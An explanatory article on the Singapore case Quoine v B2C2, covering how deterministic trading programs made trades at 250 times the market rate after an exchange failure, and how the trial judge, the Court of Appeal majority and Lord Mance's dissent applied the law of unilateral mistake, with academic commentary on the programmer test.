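# Quoine v B2C2: Singapore's courts on mistaken trades between trading programs

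## How the trades happened, and the law of mistake

*Quoine v B2C2* is a Singapore contract case about cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made while no person was watching. Late on 19 April 2017, B2C2, an English trading firm, sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate on an exchange owned by the Singapore company Quoine. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

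In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, Thorley (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, under which filled orders were irreversible. The Court of Appeal upheld that result four to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*. The Chief Justice, Menon (2020), wrote for the majority, and Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. The hardest issue in both courts was unilateral mistake, in which one party to a contract is mistaken and the other knows it or, under some rules, ought to know it. Menon knew of no earlier case in which anyone had raised that defence against contracts made by algorithms.

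### The exchange and its borrowers

Quoine's exchange kept an order book, an electronic list of open offers to buy and sell. Many of these offers come from market makers, traders that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. Quoine was the main market maker on its own exchange, with about 98% of the market-making trades there, according to its technology chief, Mario Gomez Lozada. Its Quoter Program read prices from four outside exchanges and used them to create new offers on the order book. The price of Ether on Quoine therefore depended heavily on that program's connection to the outside exchanges.

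A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and stays on the order book until someone meets that price. B2C2, which was also a market maker, placed only limit orders. A market order sets no price, so the exchange carries it out immediately at the best price on the order book, whatever that is.

The other parties to the trades were two borrowers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, whom both courts call the Counterparties. They had borrowed Ether from Quoine to trade with, and the assets in their accounts served as collateral. They would have to buy Ether with Bitcoin to repay the loans, so a rise in the price of Ether would hurt them. Quoine's software constantly checked whether their collateral was sufficient. As Menon describes the method, the software simulated buying back the borrowed Ether from the sell offers then on the order book, and compared the cost with the price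 at which the borrower had opened the position. If the collateral seemed too small for the loan, the software began a forced closure by placing market orders to buy Ether for the borrower, without contacting the borrower first.

Because the simulation used only the offers on Quoine's own order book, a shortage of offers could look like a loss. Suppose a borrower owes 100 Ether and opened the position at 0.04 Bitcoin each (these figures are invented). If the order book offers all 100 at 0.04, buying them back costs 4 Bitcoin and the borrower has lost nothing. If it offers only 20 at 0.04 and the next 80 at 1 Bitcoin each, the simulated cost is 80.8 Bitcoin. The borrower appears to have lost 76.8 Bitcoin, although the price of Ether has not moved on any other exchange.

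### From a password change to the forced closures

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems for security reasons, but through an oversight did not make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Quoine's staff should have received an error message, but the alert was off, so they learned of the failure only after the disputed trades.

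For six days trading was slow, and Quoine's old offers stayed on the order book. Other traders gradually used them up, and by the evening of 19 April the book was, in Lozada's words, "abnormally thin". At 11.31pm (all times are GMT) the software put Pulsar into forced closure.

The exchange's record shows that Pulsar paid more for Ether as the offers ran out. Its first purchases cost 0.03949 Bitcoin per Ether, close to the usual rate of about 0.04. They came from offers that Quoine had placed before its program failed and, oddly, from some of Pulsar's own. Pulsar bought the last and most expensive of Quoine's offers at 0.04233. It then bought from other traders at prices from 0.05 to 1 Bitcoin, the highest being about 25 times the usual rate. Thorley inferred that the loss of offers was causing other firms' programs to quote higher prices, though he was unsure exactly why. Then, at 11.52pm,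 B2C2's program offered Ether at 9.99999 and 10 Bitcoin. The exchange matched Pulsar's market orders with these offers because nothing cheaper was left.

Quoine argued that B2C2 had designed its program to profit from such a breakdown, so the order of events mattered. Thorley found that the Counterparties' collateral had already fallen short when B2C2's orders arrived, and that those orders did not cause the shortfall. The times support his finding for Pulsar. Tomita's forced closure came at 11.53pm, a minute after B2C2's first sales. Thorley called Tomita's position a little more complicated, but neither side suggested that this affected the case. According to a court summary from March 2018, before the trial, B2C2's prices triggered the forced closures, but the evidence at trial superseded that account.

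The exchange's software also did not check whether a borrower in forced closure could pay. Pulsar's account held about 13.5 Bitcoin, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 from it. This left Pulsar with a large negative balance and credited B2C2 with what Lozada called "non-existent Bitcoin". He accepted in cross-examination that this was poor design. With a check, the exchange would have spent only the 13.5 Bitcoin, and Quoine would have had to recover the rest of its loan from Pulsar by other means.

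Lozada learned of the trades the next morning. Under strong pressure from Pulsar, he cancelled them on 20 April and reversed the entries in the accounts. By then B2C2's program had already sold just under a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

### Where the price of 10 Bitcoin came from

B2C2's program ran around the clock on 15 exchanges. Maxime Boonen, one of the firm's two founders, had written almost all of it. The founders were the firm's only human traders, and they monitored the program between 8am and 6pm, so neither was watching at 11.52pm.

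Both courts call the program a deterministic algorithm, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, though Thorley's own phrase is "largely deterministic". Alexis Atkinson, an expert witness for B2C2, explained that this makes a program easier to test and understand. It also meant that the program could not develop its own response to an unfamiliar market, so when the order book was empty, it could only carry out the instructions Boonen had written for that case.

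In ordinary conditions, the program first copied the 20 best offers on each side of Quoine's order book. It discarded those below a certain size and calculated a price from the rest. That price then went through a series of further calculations, each of which could adjust it for a different reason, and B2C2 quoted the result.

Each step needed a number from the step before, so if the order book was empty, or its 20 best offers were all tiny, the first step would fail and the program would stop with an error. Boonen could have accepted that as a safety cut-out, but he wanted the program to run without supervision, so he had it always add artificial prices, called deep prices, to its internal copy of the order book. For Ether, the deep price was 10 Bitcoin on the selling side and 0.00001 on the buying side. The real offers determined the result until they ran out, when the program had only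 the deep price to use. Why Boonen had picked 10, and what he expected to follow from it, became a main point of dispute at the trial.

The program did not react immediately when the order book emptied because it was holding back further sell orders to limit B2C2's risk. The firm had recently sold a lot of Ether on other exchanges.

The program's limit on order size also failed to catch the abnormal price, because it measured a sell order by multiplying the quantity of Ether by B2C2's internal value for Ether, $50 at the time, and ignored the asking price. An offer to sell one Ether therefore counted as a $50 order whether the price was 0.04 Bitcoin or 10 Bitcoin. Buy orders had a minimum size of $20. In a simulation by Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, the buy order at the deep price came to only $2.43, so the program did not send it and only the selling price reached the exchange.

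In total, B2C2 sold 309.2518 Ether for 3,092.517 Bitcoin. At the market rate of 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether, it would have received about 12.4 Bitcoin. B2C2's program valued a Bitcoin at about $1,200. By the program's internal benchmarks for the two currencies, the firm sold Ether worth about $15,500 for Bitcoin worth about $3.7 million.

The two judgments give the same totals, but Thorley counts seven trades and Menon counts 13. Boonen referred to seven orders in his evidence, so the most likely explanation is that B2C2's program placed seven orders and the exchange filled some of them in parts. The legal argument does not depend on the number of trades.

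### When a mistake undoes a contract

Quoine's central defence was that the Counterparties had bought by mistake, so the sales had never been valid or could at least be cancelled. A buyer's mistake does not normally undo a sale. Courts look at what the parties said and did to decide whether they agreed, because nobody could rely on a contract if the other side could escape it by claiming a private misunderstanding. The exceptions in Singapore law come from a dispute over laser printers.

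On 8 January 2003 an employee of a company related to the online seller Digilandmall was practising with a template for changing many prices at once. He uploaded it to a live website instead of the test site. A Hewlett Packard printer that cost 3,854 Singapore dollars then appeared at $66, with the number 55 in place of its description. The error stayed up for almost five days, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers. Six friends ordered 1,606 of them. The trial judge, Rajah (2004), in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*, calculated that the six would pay $105,996 for goods worth $6,189,524. Digilandmall refused to deliver, and the six sued but lost at trial and on appeal.

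Chao (2005) separated two rules in giving the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*. Under the common law rule, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other has actual knowledge of the mistake. This is because a person who knows that an offer does not express what the other side intends cannot claim to have reached an agreement by accepting it.

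Actual knowledge covers what a person really knew and what they deliberately refused to see. Lawyers call the latter "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye. Direct proof of a state of mind is rare, so a court infers it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have realised in the same position. The court must still conclude that this particular person knew. Rajah had held that it was enough if the buyers ought to have known of the error, but Chao rejected that as a statement of the common law.

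In the printer case, there was plenty of evidence that the buyers knew about the mistake. A friend told the first buyer in an online chat that the price was probably an error, and the buyer replied that he hoped the seller had not noticed yet. He then ordered 100 printers. Another buyer looked up the normal price, found it was about US$2,000, and ordered 760. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding that all the buyers had actual knowledge of the mistake, with a slight reservation about one who had telephoned the seller later that day to check. Digilandmall's system confirmed each order automatically within minutes, but people had placed the orders, and their messages and searches showed what they were thinking. No such record could exist for the trades of 19 April 2017, because nobody at B2C2 knew of them until they were over.

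The other rule comes from equity, the principles English judges developed to soften the common law where it caused injustice. Under this rule, constructive knowledge is enough, meaning that a reasonable person in the party's position would have known of the mistake, whether or not the party did. Because that is easier to prove, Chao also required unconscionable conduct by the party who wants to keep the bargain. Suspecting an error and deliberately saying nothing could qualify, but carelessness alone could not, since the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care. If both elements are present, the contract is voidable, so it stands until a court or the wronged party sets it aside.

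The difference between void and voidable matters most to third parties. They can acquire no rights under a void contract, however innocent they are. If the contract is only voidable, a court can take account of what they have bought in good faith and can attach conditions to the relief. Chao gave this flexibility as a reason for keeping an equitable rule, at a time when the English Court of Appeal had denied that equity could relieve parties from a mistake they shared.

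The equitable rule is the less settled of the two. The court in *Digilandmall* found actual knowledge, so it did not need equity to decide the case. The rule also combines constructive knowledge with unconscionable conduct, and the two are hard to reconcile. Menon acknowledged this problem in 2020 but did not resolve it. Constructive knowledge depends on what a person should have known, while Chao held that unconscionable conduct must rest on what the person did know. It is not obvious how someone can take unfair advantage of a mistake they are unaware of.

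Both rules also depend on what the mistake is about. At common law it must be about a term of the contract. A false belief about the surrounding circumstances does not count, even if the other side knows of it. That distinction goes back to *Smith v. Hughes*, decided by the Queen's Bench in June 1871. A farmer showed a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of new oats, and the trainer agreed to buy. The trainer later refused to complete the purchase, saying he had agreed to buy old oats. The jury found for him, but the appeal judges ordered a new trial because the jury might have misunderstood the question.

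If the farmer realised only that the trainer believed the oats were old, the trainer was still bound. He had agreed to buy those oats, and his belief about their age was only his reason for buying. According to the law report's headnote, a seller's "passive acquiescence" in the buyer's self-deception does not entitle the buyer to avoid the contract. But if the farmer realised that the trainer believed the farmer was *promising* old oats, the two men had not agreed to the same bargain, and the trainer could escape the contract.

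English judges still apply the distinction. Menon cites a 2008 case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, in which one company settled a claim over delay to a ship. Its employee had miscalculated the sum because he thought the ship had finished unloading on 13 October 2006, not 24 October. The other side noticed and kept quiet. The court upheld the settlement because the unloading date was a background fact, not a term of the agreement. Menon left open whether equity in Singapore could help a party in that position.

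The mistake in the printer case was easy to classify because $66 was the stated price, and the price is a term. The Counterparties' market orders stated no price. They told the exchange to buy at the best price on the order book, and it did exactly that. If the Counterparties assumed that this price would be near 0.04 Bitcoin, their mistake may have been about a term of the sale, as Thorley held, or only about how well the exchange was working, as the appeal majority held.

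## What the trial judge and the appeal majority decided

Quoine made two main arguments for cancelling the trades. It argued that its agreement with B2C2 allowed this, and that the sales were invalid because the Counterparties had made a mistake. Both courts rejected both arguments, though they disagreed about what the mistake was.

### The terms of the exchange

B2C2's claim rested on a sentence in the terms and conditions that Boonen had accepted online in June 2015. It provided that once the exchange had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this stopped users from backing out of their trades but left Quoine free to cancel them. Thorley disagreed because "irreversible" was unqualified and the sentences on either side limited Quoine's own liability, so this part of the terms plainly dealt with Quoine as well as its users.

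Menon agreed. He also rejected a suggestion by two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, that Quoine had acted as the traders' agent, so that only their instructions to it were irreversible and not the resulting trades. He thought Quoine was no more an agent than the operator of a messaging app is when two users make a contract on it.

Quoine also relied on a document called "Risks in Virtual Currency Transactions", which it had posted on its website on 22 March 2017, four weeks before the trades. The document described ten risks and, under the heading of system risks, warned that Quoine "may cancel the transaction" if it found that a trade had taken effect at an "aberrant value". Quoine argued that posting the document had given it a right to cancel, because the terms and conditions allowed Quoine to change them "with or without providing notice".

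Both courts held that Quoine had not changed its terms by publishing the risk document. The terms provided that Quoine would post or email any changes, and that users who stayed on the exchange afterwards accepted them. That only makes sense if users can learn of the changes. Quoine did not have to write to each user, but it did have to draw attention to the change, for example with a notice on the website. It had put the risk document behind a separate link, and nothing connected it to the terms. Thorley thought that even "the most assiduous reader" would have had no reason to look for an amendment there.

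If the clause had been part of the agreement, Thorley would have found it clear enough to enforce, but Menon thought it would not have covered these trades. He read it as dealing with system failures that produced a price the customer had not intended. B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price that Boonen had set for an empty order book, and the exchange had correctly matched it with the Counterparties' orders. Menon did not think a wider reading could be right, because it would have let Quoine cancel any trade it considered unreasonable.

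Quoine also argued that the agreement contained an unwritten right to reverse abnormal trades. A Singapore court will imply a term only if the parties overlooked an issue and the contract needs the term to work commercially. This agreement already ruled out reversal, so there was no gap to fill. Thorley added that finality had a commercial purpose. Market makers manage their risk across several exchanges at once, so doubt about a trade on one can affect their whole position.

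Quoine tried to support the implied term by showing that cancellation was normal practice. Lozada and Tseung Wai Kit, a co-founder of Pulsar, gave written evidence that stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and cryptocurrency exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken could cancel clearly erroneous trades. Thorley struck this evidence out as irrelevant. Those exchanges had express terms allowing cancellation, so their rules showed at most that B2C2 might have agreed to such a term if Quoine had proposed one. Boonen testified that he would have refused because he had concerns about Quoine as an operator. Quoine added an express right to reverse abnormal trades in September 2017, five months after the disputed trades.

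### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine therefore had to challenge the sales themselves. B2C2 argued that Quoine bought from one user and sold to the other in every trade, so a mistake by the Counterparties would not have affected B2C2's contracts. Both courts held that B2C2 had sold directly to the Counterparties, which meant Quoine was relying on a mistake in contracts to which it was not a party. Menon assumed, without deciding, that it could do so.

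The larger difficulty was that the defence required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, or at least to have had reason to know, and nobody there had known about the trades. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, which would have defeated the defence. Quoine asked the court to imagine that the traders had met on the "floor of the exchange" that night, and to consider what they would have known and agreed to face to face. This favoured Quoine, since a person selling at 250 times the market rate would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

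Thorley rejected both approaches. He found the imaginary meeting "wholly artificial" because everyone involved had chosen to trade through computers, knowing that no person would take part in any particular trade. He asked instead whose intention lies behind what a machine does. With a kitchen blender, it is the intention that the person who fills it and turns it on has while it is running. But the person who starts a trading program does not decide how it will respond to the market, because the programmer has already decided that. For deterministic algorithms, Thorley therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the relevant part of the program. Here that meant Boonen's state of mind in June 2016, ten months before the trades, when he set the deep price at 10 Bitcoin.

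The majority reached a similar rule by first asking how programs make contracts. Menon drew on *Software Solutions Partners*, a 2007 English case about software for selling insurance. Insurers agreed their criteria with the software company in advance. A broker then entered a customer's details, and the software calculated quotes, checked whether the risk met an insurer's criteria and, if the customer accepted, produced the policy without asking the insurer. The English court held that the policy bound the insurer even while the insurer was unaware of it, because by using the system the insurer had agreed to accept the contracts the system generated. The court compared this to a ticket machine in a car park, where the owner makes an offer by keeping the machine ready and the customer accepts by putting in money.

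By the same reasoning, B2C2 and the Counterparties made a contract each time one program accepted the other's offer, even though neither side knew of the contract or its terms, so there was no point in looking for the parties' knowledge at that moment. Menon instead traced the program's actions back to the person who had determined them. He also refused to treat the parties as if they had taken a last look at the price, since they could have bargained for a right to review trades before the trades became final but had not done so.

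Thorley had considered what the programmer knew when writing the program. Menon extended the period up to the moment of contract and included the knowledge of anyone running the program. Otherwise, a trader could learn after writing a program that others were about to trade by mistake, leave it running to profit, and keep the proceeds.

Menon answered the objection that a programmer cannot know of a mistake nobody has made yet. He said the programmer need not foresee the exact mistake, because what matters in law is the type of mistake and whether the programmer meant to exploit it. Under this programmer test, the question was whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that the offer would "only ever be accepted" by someone who was making a mistake, and meant to profit from it.

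The words "only ever" make the test hard to meet. A programmer who thinks that someone might accept an offer for several reasons, including a mistake, does not meet it. Menon also gave a looser version, which requires only that the programmer contemplated, or ought to have contemplated, that a mistake might arise, and designed the program to exploit it. Both versions depend on the programmer's purpose, so Boonen's reasons for choosing 10 Bitcoin were central to the case.

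### What Boonen intended

When Boonen first wrote the program in 2014, its deep price on the selling side was close to infinity. He later reduced it to a figure that was still the same for every currency pair and came to about 50 Bitcoin for one Ether. On 16 June 2016 he gave each pair its own deep price and chose 10 Bitcoin for Ether. Kapoor, Quoine's expert, saw an exploitative motive in the change. He reasoned that the exchange was likely to reject an extreme price, so a lower one was more likely to result in a trade.

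Boonen accepted that he had wanted to avoid rejection, but he gave other reasons too. B2C2 had begun to trade more currencies, including the volatile South African rand, and a single figure no longer suited them all. He also used the deep price as a circuit breaker, in case the market moved drastically or another part of the program had a bug, and he thought 50 was too high for that. Finally, the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

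Kapoor next argued that the program was one-sided. It had placed only the sell order at the deep price, and it did not cap the Bitcoin B2C2 could receive for its Ether. Boonen replied that the minimum order size kept trivial orders off the exchange, while the maximum stopped B2C2 from selling too much Ether, which he regarded as the riskier currency. Thorley accepted this explanation and observed that a cap on the proceeds would have protected the Counterparties at B2C2's expense.

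The most suspicious fact was that Boonen had changed the settings of B2C2's program on 13 April 2017, the day that Quoine's Quoter Program failed. Kapoor suggested that B2C2 might have noticed the shortage of orders and made its program quote more often, but he had not been able to examine the code for the supposed change and conceded that he could not be certain. Atkinson, B2C2's expert, concluded from the data that the program had quoted equally often before and after that date. Thorley believed Boonen, who said that the change was a routine adjustment to the way the program balanced B2C2's holdings, that Quoine's market in Ether and Bitcoin was small, and that he did not check it every day.

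Kapoor also wanted to give evidence that the deep prices were "stub quotes", which he considered market manipulation. Thorley excluded this evidence because Quoine had raised it too late, and because he could judge Boonen's motives without an expert on regulation.

Quoine's most serious accusation was that Boonen had set the deep price to trigger forced closures and profit from them. Thorley found nothing to suggest that Boonen had ever thought about the exchange's borrowers and their lenders. Boonen said it would have made no sense to put so much effort into "seven little orders" on "a tiny platform".

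The next morning, Boonen first wondered whether his own program had an error, and then whether the exchange did. He also sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that the email proved he had recognised a mistake. Menon replied that it showed only what Boonen thought after the contracts were complete, which was too late to be relevant. He added that someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted this way.

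Thorley did not find Boonen's motives purely defensive. Boonen admitted that he had hoped to profit if anyone ever traded at the deep price, and Thorley found that Boonen would have known that someone's error might be the cause. But Boonen had thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in detail how it might happen. Thorley called the programming "opportunistic" but "in no respect sinister".

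That finding largely decided the question of knowledge. To have actual knowledge of the mistake, Boonen would have had to believe that no trader would pay 10 Bitcoin except by mistake. Thorley concluded that Boonen did not believe this, partly because Boonen had chosen a price that the exchange would not reject. The inference is open to question, since a programmer could want the exchange to accept an order and still expect only a mistaken buyer to pay its price. Thorley called this the most troubling aspect of the case.

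For constructive knowledge, Thorley considered a reasonable person in Boonen's exact position who knew Boonen's reasons and motives. He had already found those reasons rational, so once he had rejected actual knowledge, he thought there could be no constructive knowledge either. This narrow comparison made it almost certain that he would reach the same finding on both kinds of knowledge.

He would also have found no unconscionable conduct, particularly given Quoine's own failures. Besides the faults already described, Quoine's software had nothing to stop trading when the order book was empty, block abnormal prices or keep forced closures within a price range.

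Menon saw no reason to overturn these findings, since Thorley had heard the witnesses. Menon said that to know of the mistake, Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the failure of the Quoter Program to the trades at the deep price. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that a programmer need not foresee the exact mistake.

### A mistake about the price or about the exchange

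The two courts disagreed about what the Counterparties had got wrong. Tseung gave evidence that Pulsar had never contemplated trading at prices so far from the market. Quoine's documents did not support that belief, and the risk document warned borrowers that they might have to trade at "a very unfavorable price". But B2C2 had not cross-examined Tseung, and Thorley accepted that the belief was genuine. He treated it as a mistake about the price, and therefore about a fundamental term of the sales.

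Menon also accepted that the belief was genuine, but he did not accept that it was about a term of the contract. The programs on both sides had arrived at the price and had worked as intended. The Counterparties' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail, or that safeguards would stop trading if it did. Menon compared this to a case in which B tells A something false, and A therefore accepts a bad price from C, who had no part in the falsehood and does not know of it. The contract between A and C still stands. The Counterparties were in A's position, Quoine in B's and B2C2 in C's.

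He also relied on *Statoil*, the case of the miscalculated settlement. The Counterparties had a weaker case than the company that miscalculated, because the other side in *Statoil* had noticed the error and Boonen had not.

In the majority's view, then, the common law defence failed regardless of what Boonen knew. They still considered his knowledge because they had left open whether equity could help a party whose mistake was not about a term. A later court could therefore treat the programmer test as unnecessary to the majority's decision on the common law rule, and give it less weight on that point.

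Quoine's other defences also failed. It argued that the two sides had shared a mistake about the price, but B2C2 had set its price deliberately. It also argued that B2C2 would be unjustly enriched, but a court will not normally take away a gain that someone is entitled to under a valid contract.

### Trust, damages and Quoine's bankruptcy

B2C2 had also claimed that Quoine held the Bitcoin in B2C2's account on trust. Whether an exchange holds assets on trust matters most if it becomes insolvent. Its creditors generally have no claim to trust assets, whereas a customer with an ordinary account balance is one of those creditors.

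Thorley found that there was a trust. Quoine did not dispute at trial that cryptocurrency could be property, and Thorley agreed that it could, because it is an identifiable thing of value. Quoine kept customers' assets apart from its own, which he took as proof that it intended to hold them on trust.

The majority reversed this part of his decision. Menon held that separating assets is not enough to show an intention to create a trust, and he doubted that Quoine had really separated them. Lozada had explained that Quoine's database recorded what each customer owned, but that the offline wallet might hold a different amount. If it held too little, Quoine would buy more. Menon thought this resembled a bank deposit, where the bank owes the customer the balance. The risk document also warned customers that Quoine would not be able to return their assets if it went bankrupt. Since there was no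 intention to create a trust, Menon did not have to decide whether Bitcoin is property, though he saw "much to commend" in the view that it is.

B2C2 was still entitled to the proceeds of the trades under its contract, but Thorley had refused to order specific performance, which would have made Quoine carry out the contract by handing over the Bitcoin itself. The price of Bitcoin had risen substantially since April 2017, so having to buy it at the current price would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was also a market maker, not an investor, and its program had started selling the Bitcoin as soon as it arrived. Thorley saw no great difficulty in assessing damages for a volatile asset. An English High Court judge later refused specific performance in another cryptocurrency case, and *Crypto damages quantification*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, calls that decision consistent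 with Thorley's approach.

In February 2018 the parties agreed to leave the amount of damages to a later hearing, where the court would also have to consider a clause limiting Quoine's liability. After the appeal, news coverage such as The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine over multimillion-dollar bitcoin trade* reported that Quoine had to pay damages. There appears to be no public record of an assessment or settlement, so it is unclear what B2C2 received.

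Quoine later became part of the FTX cryptocurrency group and filed for bankruptcy in the United States when the group collapsed in November 2022. The Singapore International Commercial Court recognised those proceedings in February 2025, in *Re Quoine Pte Ltd and others*. If Quoine still owed B2C2 money when it filed, B2C2 would have had to claim as a creditor, because the Court of Appeal had held that there was no trust.

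## Lord Mance's dissent and the criticism of the programmer test

Lord Mance agreed with the majority on most of the case, including that Quoine's agreement with B2C2 gave Quoine no right to cancel. He disagreed about unilateral mistake. He thought the sales were voidable, so Quoine's appeal should have succeeded.

Lord Mance also thought Quoine could rely on the mistake of its borrowers, the Counterparties. Menon had only assumed that it could. A lender that closes a borrower's position must consider the borrower's interests, and the Counterparties plainly needed Quoine to reverse the trades if the law allowed it.

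### Why he turned to equity

Lord Mance agreed with the majority that the Counterparties had made no mistake about a term, so the common law gave no relief. He did not want to extend the common law rule, because that would have made the sales void. A program like B2C2's might resell what it had bought to innocent buyers before any person noticed a problem.

Lord Mance nevertheless thought the mistake was as fundamental as the one in the printer case, *Digilandmall*. Any human trader looking at the trades would have seen that nobody would knowingly sell Bitcoin so cheaply in that market. The majority had left open whether equity could give relief for a mistake that was not about a contract term, and Mance held that it could. In *Digilandmall*, Chao had mentioned, without adopting, a "wider and perhaps open-ended category" of fundamental mistake as one possible role for equity.

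The two judges also disagreed about why the law excuses mistakes. Menon thought that a known mistake about a term means the parties never agreed. Mance thought that a contract could exist on any objective view and that judges made an exception for the sake of justice. His account makes the doctrine easier to adapt, because a court can grant relief even where offer and acceptance match exactly, as they did here.

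Mance still had to address Chao's requirement of unconscionable conduct, which seems to presuppose that a party knows of the mistake. He reasoned that the conduct could come after the contract was made. Once a party discovers the mistake, it knows everything that makes it unfair, in Chao's words, "to insist that the contract be performed". Mance concluded that B2C2 could not in good conscience keep a gain that it had recognised at once as the result of a major error.

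Lord Mance relied partly on his own judgment in a 2004 English case, *McDonald v Coys of Kensington*. A man had bought a car that, through the seller's mistake, came with a valuable number plate. He refused to give the plate back, and the court held that he had been unjustly enriched. The comparison only partly helps Quoine, because the car buyer had never bargained for the plate, whereas B2C2 had offered its Ether at exactly the price it received.

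Australian lawyers disagree about whether merely keeping a benefit can be unconscionable. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, report that two senior judges have suggested it can, in remarks that did not decide their cases. The academics Rick Bigwood and Pauline Ridge argue that the exploitation must take place when the parties make the transaction. Their argument concerns a separate doctrine that protects people with a special disadvantage, but if it applied here it would defeat Mance's solution, because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they were made.

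### What a reasonable trader would have thought

Under Lord Mance's test, a court considers whether every reasonable trader on the exchange who knew what was happening would have seen the trades as the result of a gross and unintended error. If so, the court can set the trades aside, after weighing matters such as fault and the interests of innocent buyers. The answer is the same whether the court imagines the traders learning the facts before, during or after the trades.

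Lord Mance's approach looks like the imaginary meeting on the floor of the exchange that Thorley had rejected as artificial. Mance said it was different because he considered how a trader would have understood the trades as they had happened, rather than guessing what the parties would have agreed face to face.

Lord Mance thought it was more artificial to judge contracts made in April 2017 by what Boonen had believed in June 2016. In an ordinary case of mistake, the state of the market is important evidence. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means a price per piece, a buyer who knows the market will recognise the mistake. Thorley's method left out the market on the night of the trades, although nothing in that market innocently explained a price 250 times the usual rate.

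Mance also compared his test to the law on dishonesty, where a court first finds out what a person knew and then judges their conduct by an objective standard. The comparison is imperfect, because his test gives the trader knowledge that nobody at B2C2 had at the time.

Mance summed up his view by calling computers "outworkers, not overlords". An outworker works for a business away from its premises. Mance meant that traders who delegate their dealings to a program accept its ordinary results, but not whatever it does when the system around it has plainly broken down.

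Lord Mance's main evidence was B2C2's email to Quoine about a "database breakdown", sent at 6.15 the next morning. He found it curious that Thorley's judgment did not mention the email. Boonen had testified that, after checking for errors, he thought "something incredible" must have happened in the market. Mance did not believe that this thought could have lasted more than a second, since Boonen's connections to 15 exchanges would have shown him that nothing of the kind had happened.

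The majority, by contrast, took the email as a sign that Boonen had planned nothing. Both readings are reasonable, because the judges were using the email to answer different questions. The email is good evidence of what an informed trader would conclude on seeing the trades, but weak evidence of what Boonen had in mind when he chose the deep price ten months earlier.

Mance sometimes framed his test as what a reasonable trader would have realised, and sometimes as what B2C2 itself would have realised. Because of the email, the answer here was the same either way, so he did not decide what should happen if a careless trader would have missed an error that a reasonable one would have seen.

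### Can a programmer know of a future mistake?

Before the appeal judgment, critics had objected to how Thorley's test dealt with timing. In a 2019 article that Menon quotes, Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer pointed out that the Counterparties were mistaken at the time of the trades, but the last human input into B2C2's program must have come earlier. They suggested that the law might treat the programmer's state of mind as continuing as long as the code stayed consistent with it.

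Kelvin Low and Mik (2019), in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*, thought it unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer "a la Nostradamus". Programmers include fallback prices precisely because they cannot predict the future, so Low and Mik found it difficult to imagine one who would ever have the necessary knowledge.

Menon's reply, that programmers need only know of the type of mistake, answers the logical objection. Someone who writes a program to catch other people's typing errors knows enough to meet the test, even without knowing who will make one or when.

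The programmer test is still hard to meet in practice. Mance observed that unless Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, he would have had to believe that every possible trade at 10 Bitcoin would be a mistake. A programmer preparing for unknown events will rarely believe that. Boonen had described the deep price as a precaution for when "the unfathomable actually crystallises", and a purpose that vague makes it hard to prove that he expected only mistakes. Menon's decision to also count later knowledge helps only if someone learns of the problem in time, which is unlikely when a program trades at midnight with nobody watching.

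Low and Mik illustrated the unfairness by reversing the roles in the printer case. In their example, a seller offers a $3,854 printer for $66 by mistake, and a program written months earlier to buy cheap printers orders a thousand. The seller would have to prove what the programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer could reply that shops sometimes sell off old stock cheaply, and would probably win, whereas a human buyer who saw the same offer might well lose.

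They also accused Thorley of confusing knowledge with motive and so turning the law of mistake into a weak form of deceit. The criticism applies to the appeal judgment too, because Menon also required a purpose to exploit the mistake. As Mance noted, a human party who knows of a mistake about a term loses the contract at common law merely by staying silent. The programmer test therefore makes relief harder to obtain against a party that uses a program.

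Commentators have since disagreed about the ruling. According to Cheong and Zou, Loke (2020), in *Mistakes in Algorithmic Trading of Cryptocurrencies*, finds the majority's common law reasoning sound, because a court that judges agreement objectively should correct only mistakes about terms. Ooi (2018), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, argues that people should be bound by what their software communicates unless the other party knows of the mistake. Cheong and Zou report that he thinks this rule fits the result in *Quoine* and helps commercial certainty. But Ooi and Soh (2020), in *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms*, warn that for some automated software it may be impossible to find anyone with the required knowledge, and suggest that Lord Mance's approach "may provide a viable solution".

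Cheong and Zou themselves find the programmer test less troubling for deterministic algorithms, because what the program does still follows from what the programmer intended. Low and Mik answered this well in a later article in the *Law Quarterly Review*, which Fu summarises in *Algorithmic Contracts*. They argued that the courts had concentrated on the program, which was predictable, and overlooked how unpredictable the market was. Boonen knew exactly what his program would do if the order book emptied, but he could not know why it would empty, and a court needs to know the reason to decide whether a buyer has made a mistake.

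The same article pointed out that *Quoine* was an unusually easy case, because the programmer also made the firm's business decisions. Large programs usually have many programmers, who follow instructions from managers or clients. Fu adds that if a trader buys a finished program, it would seem absurd to examine the mind of a developer who has never heard of the trader. Menon's test also covers the knowledge of whoever runs the program, but that person may know little about how it sets prices.

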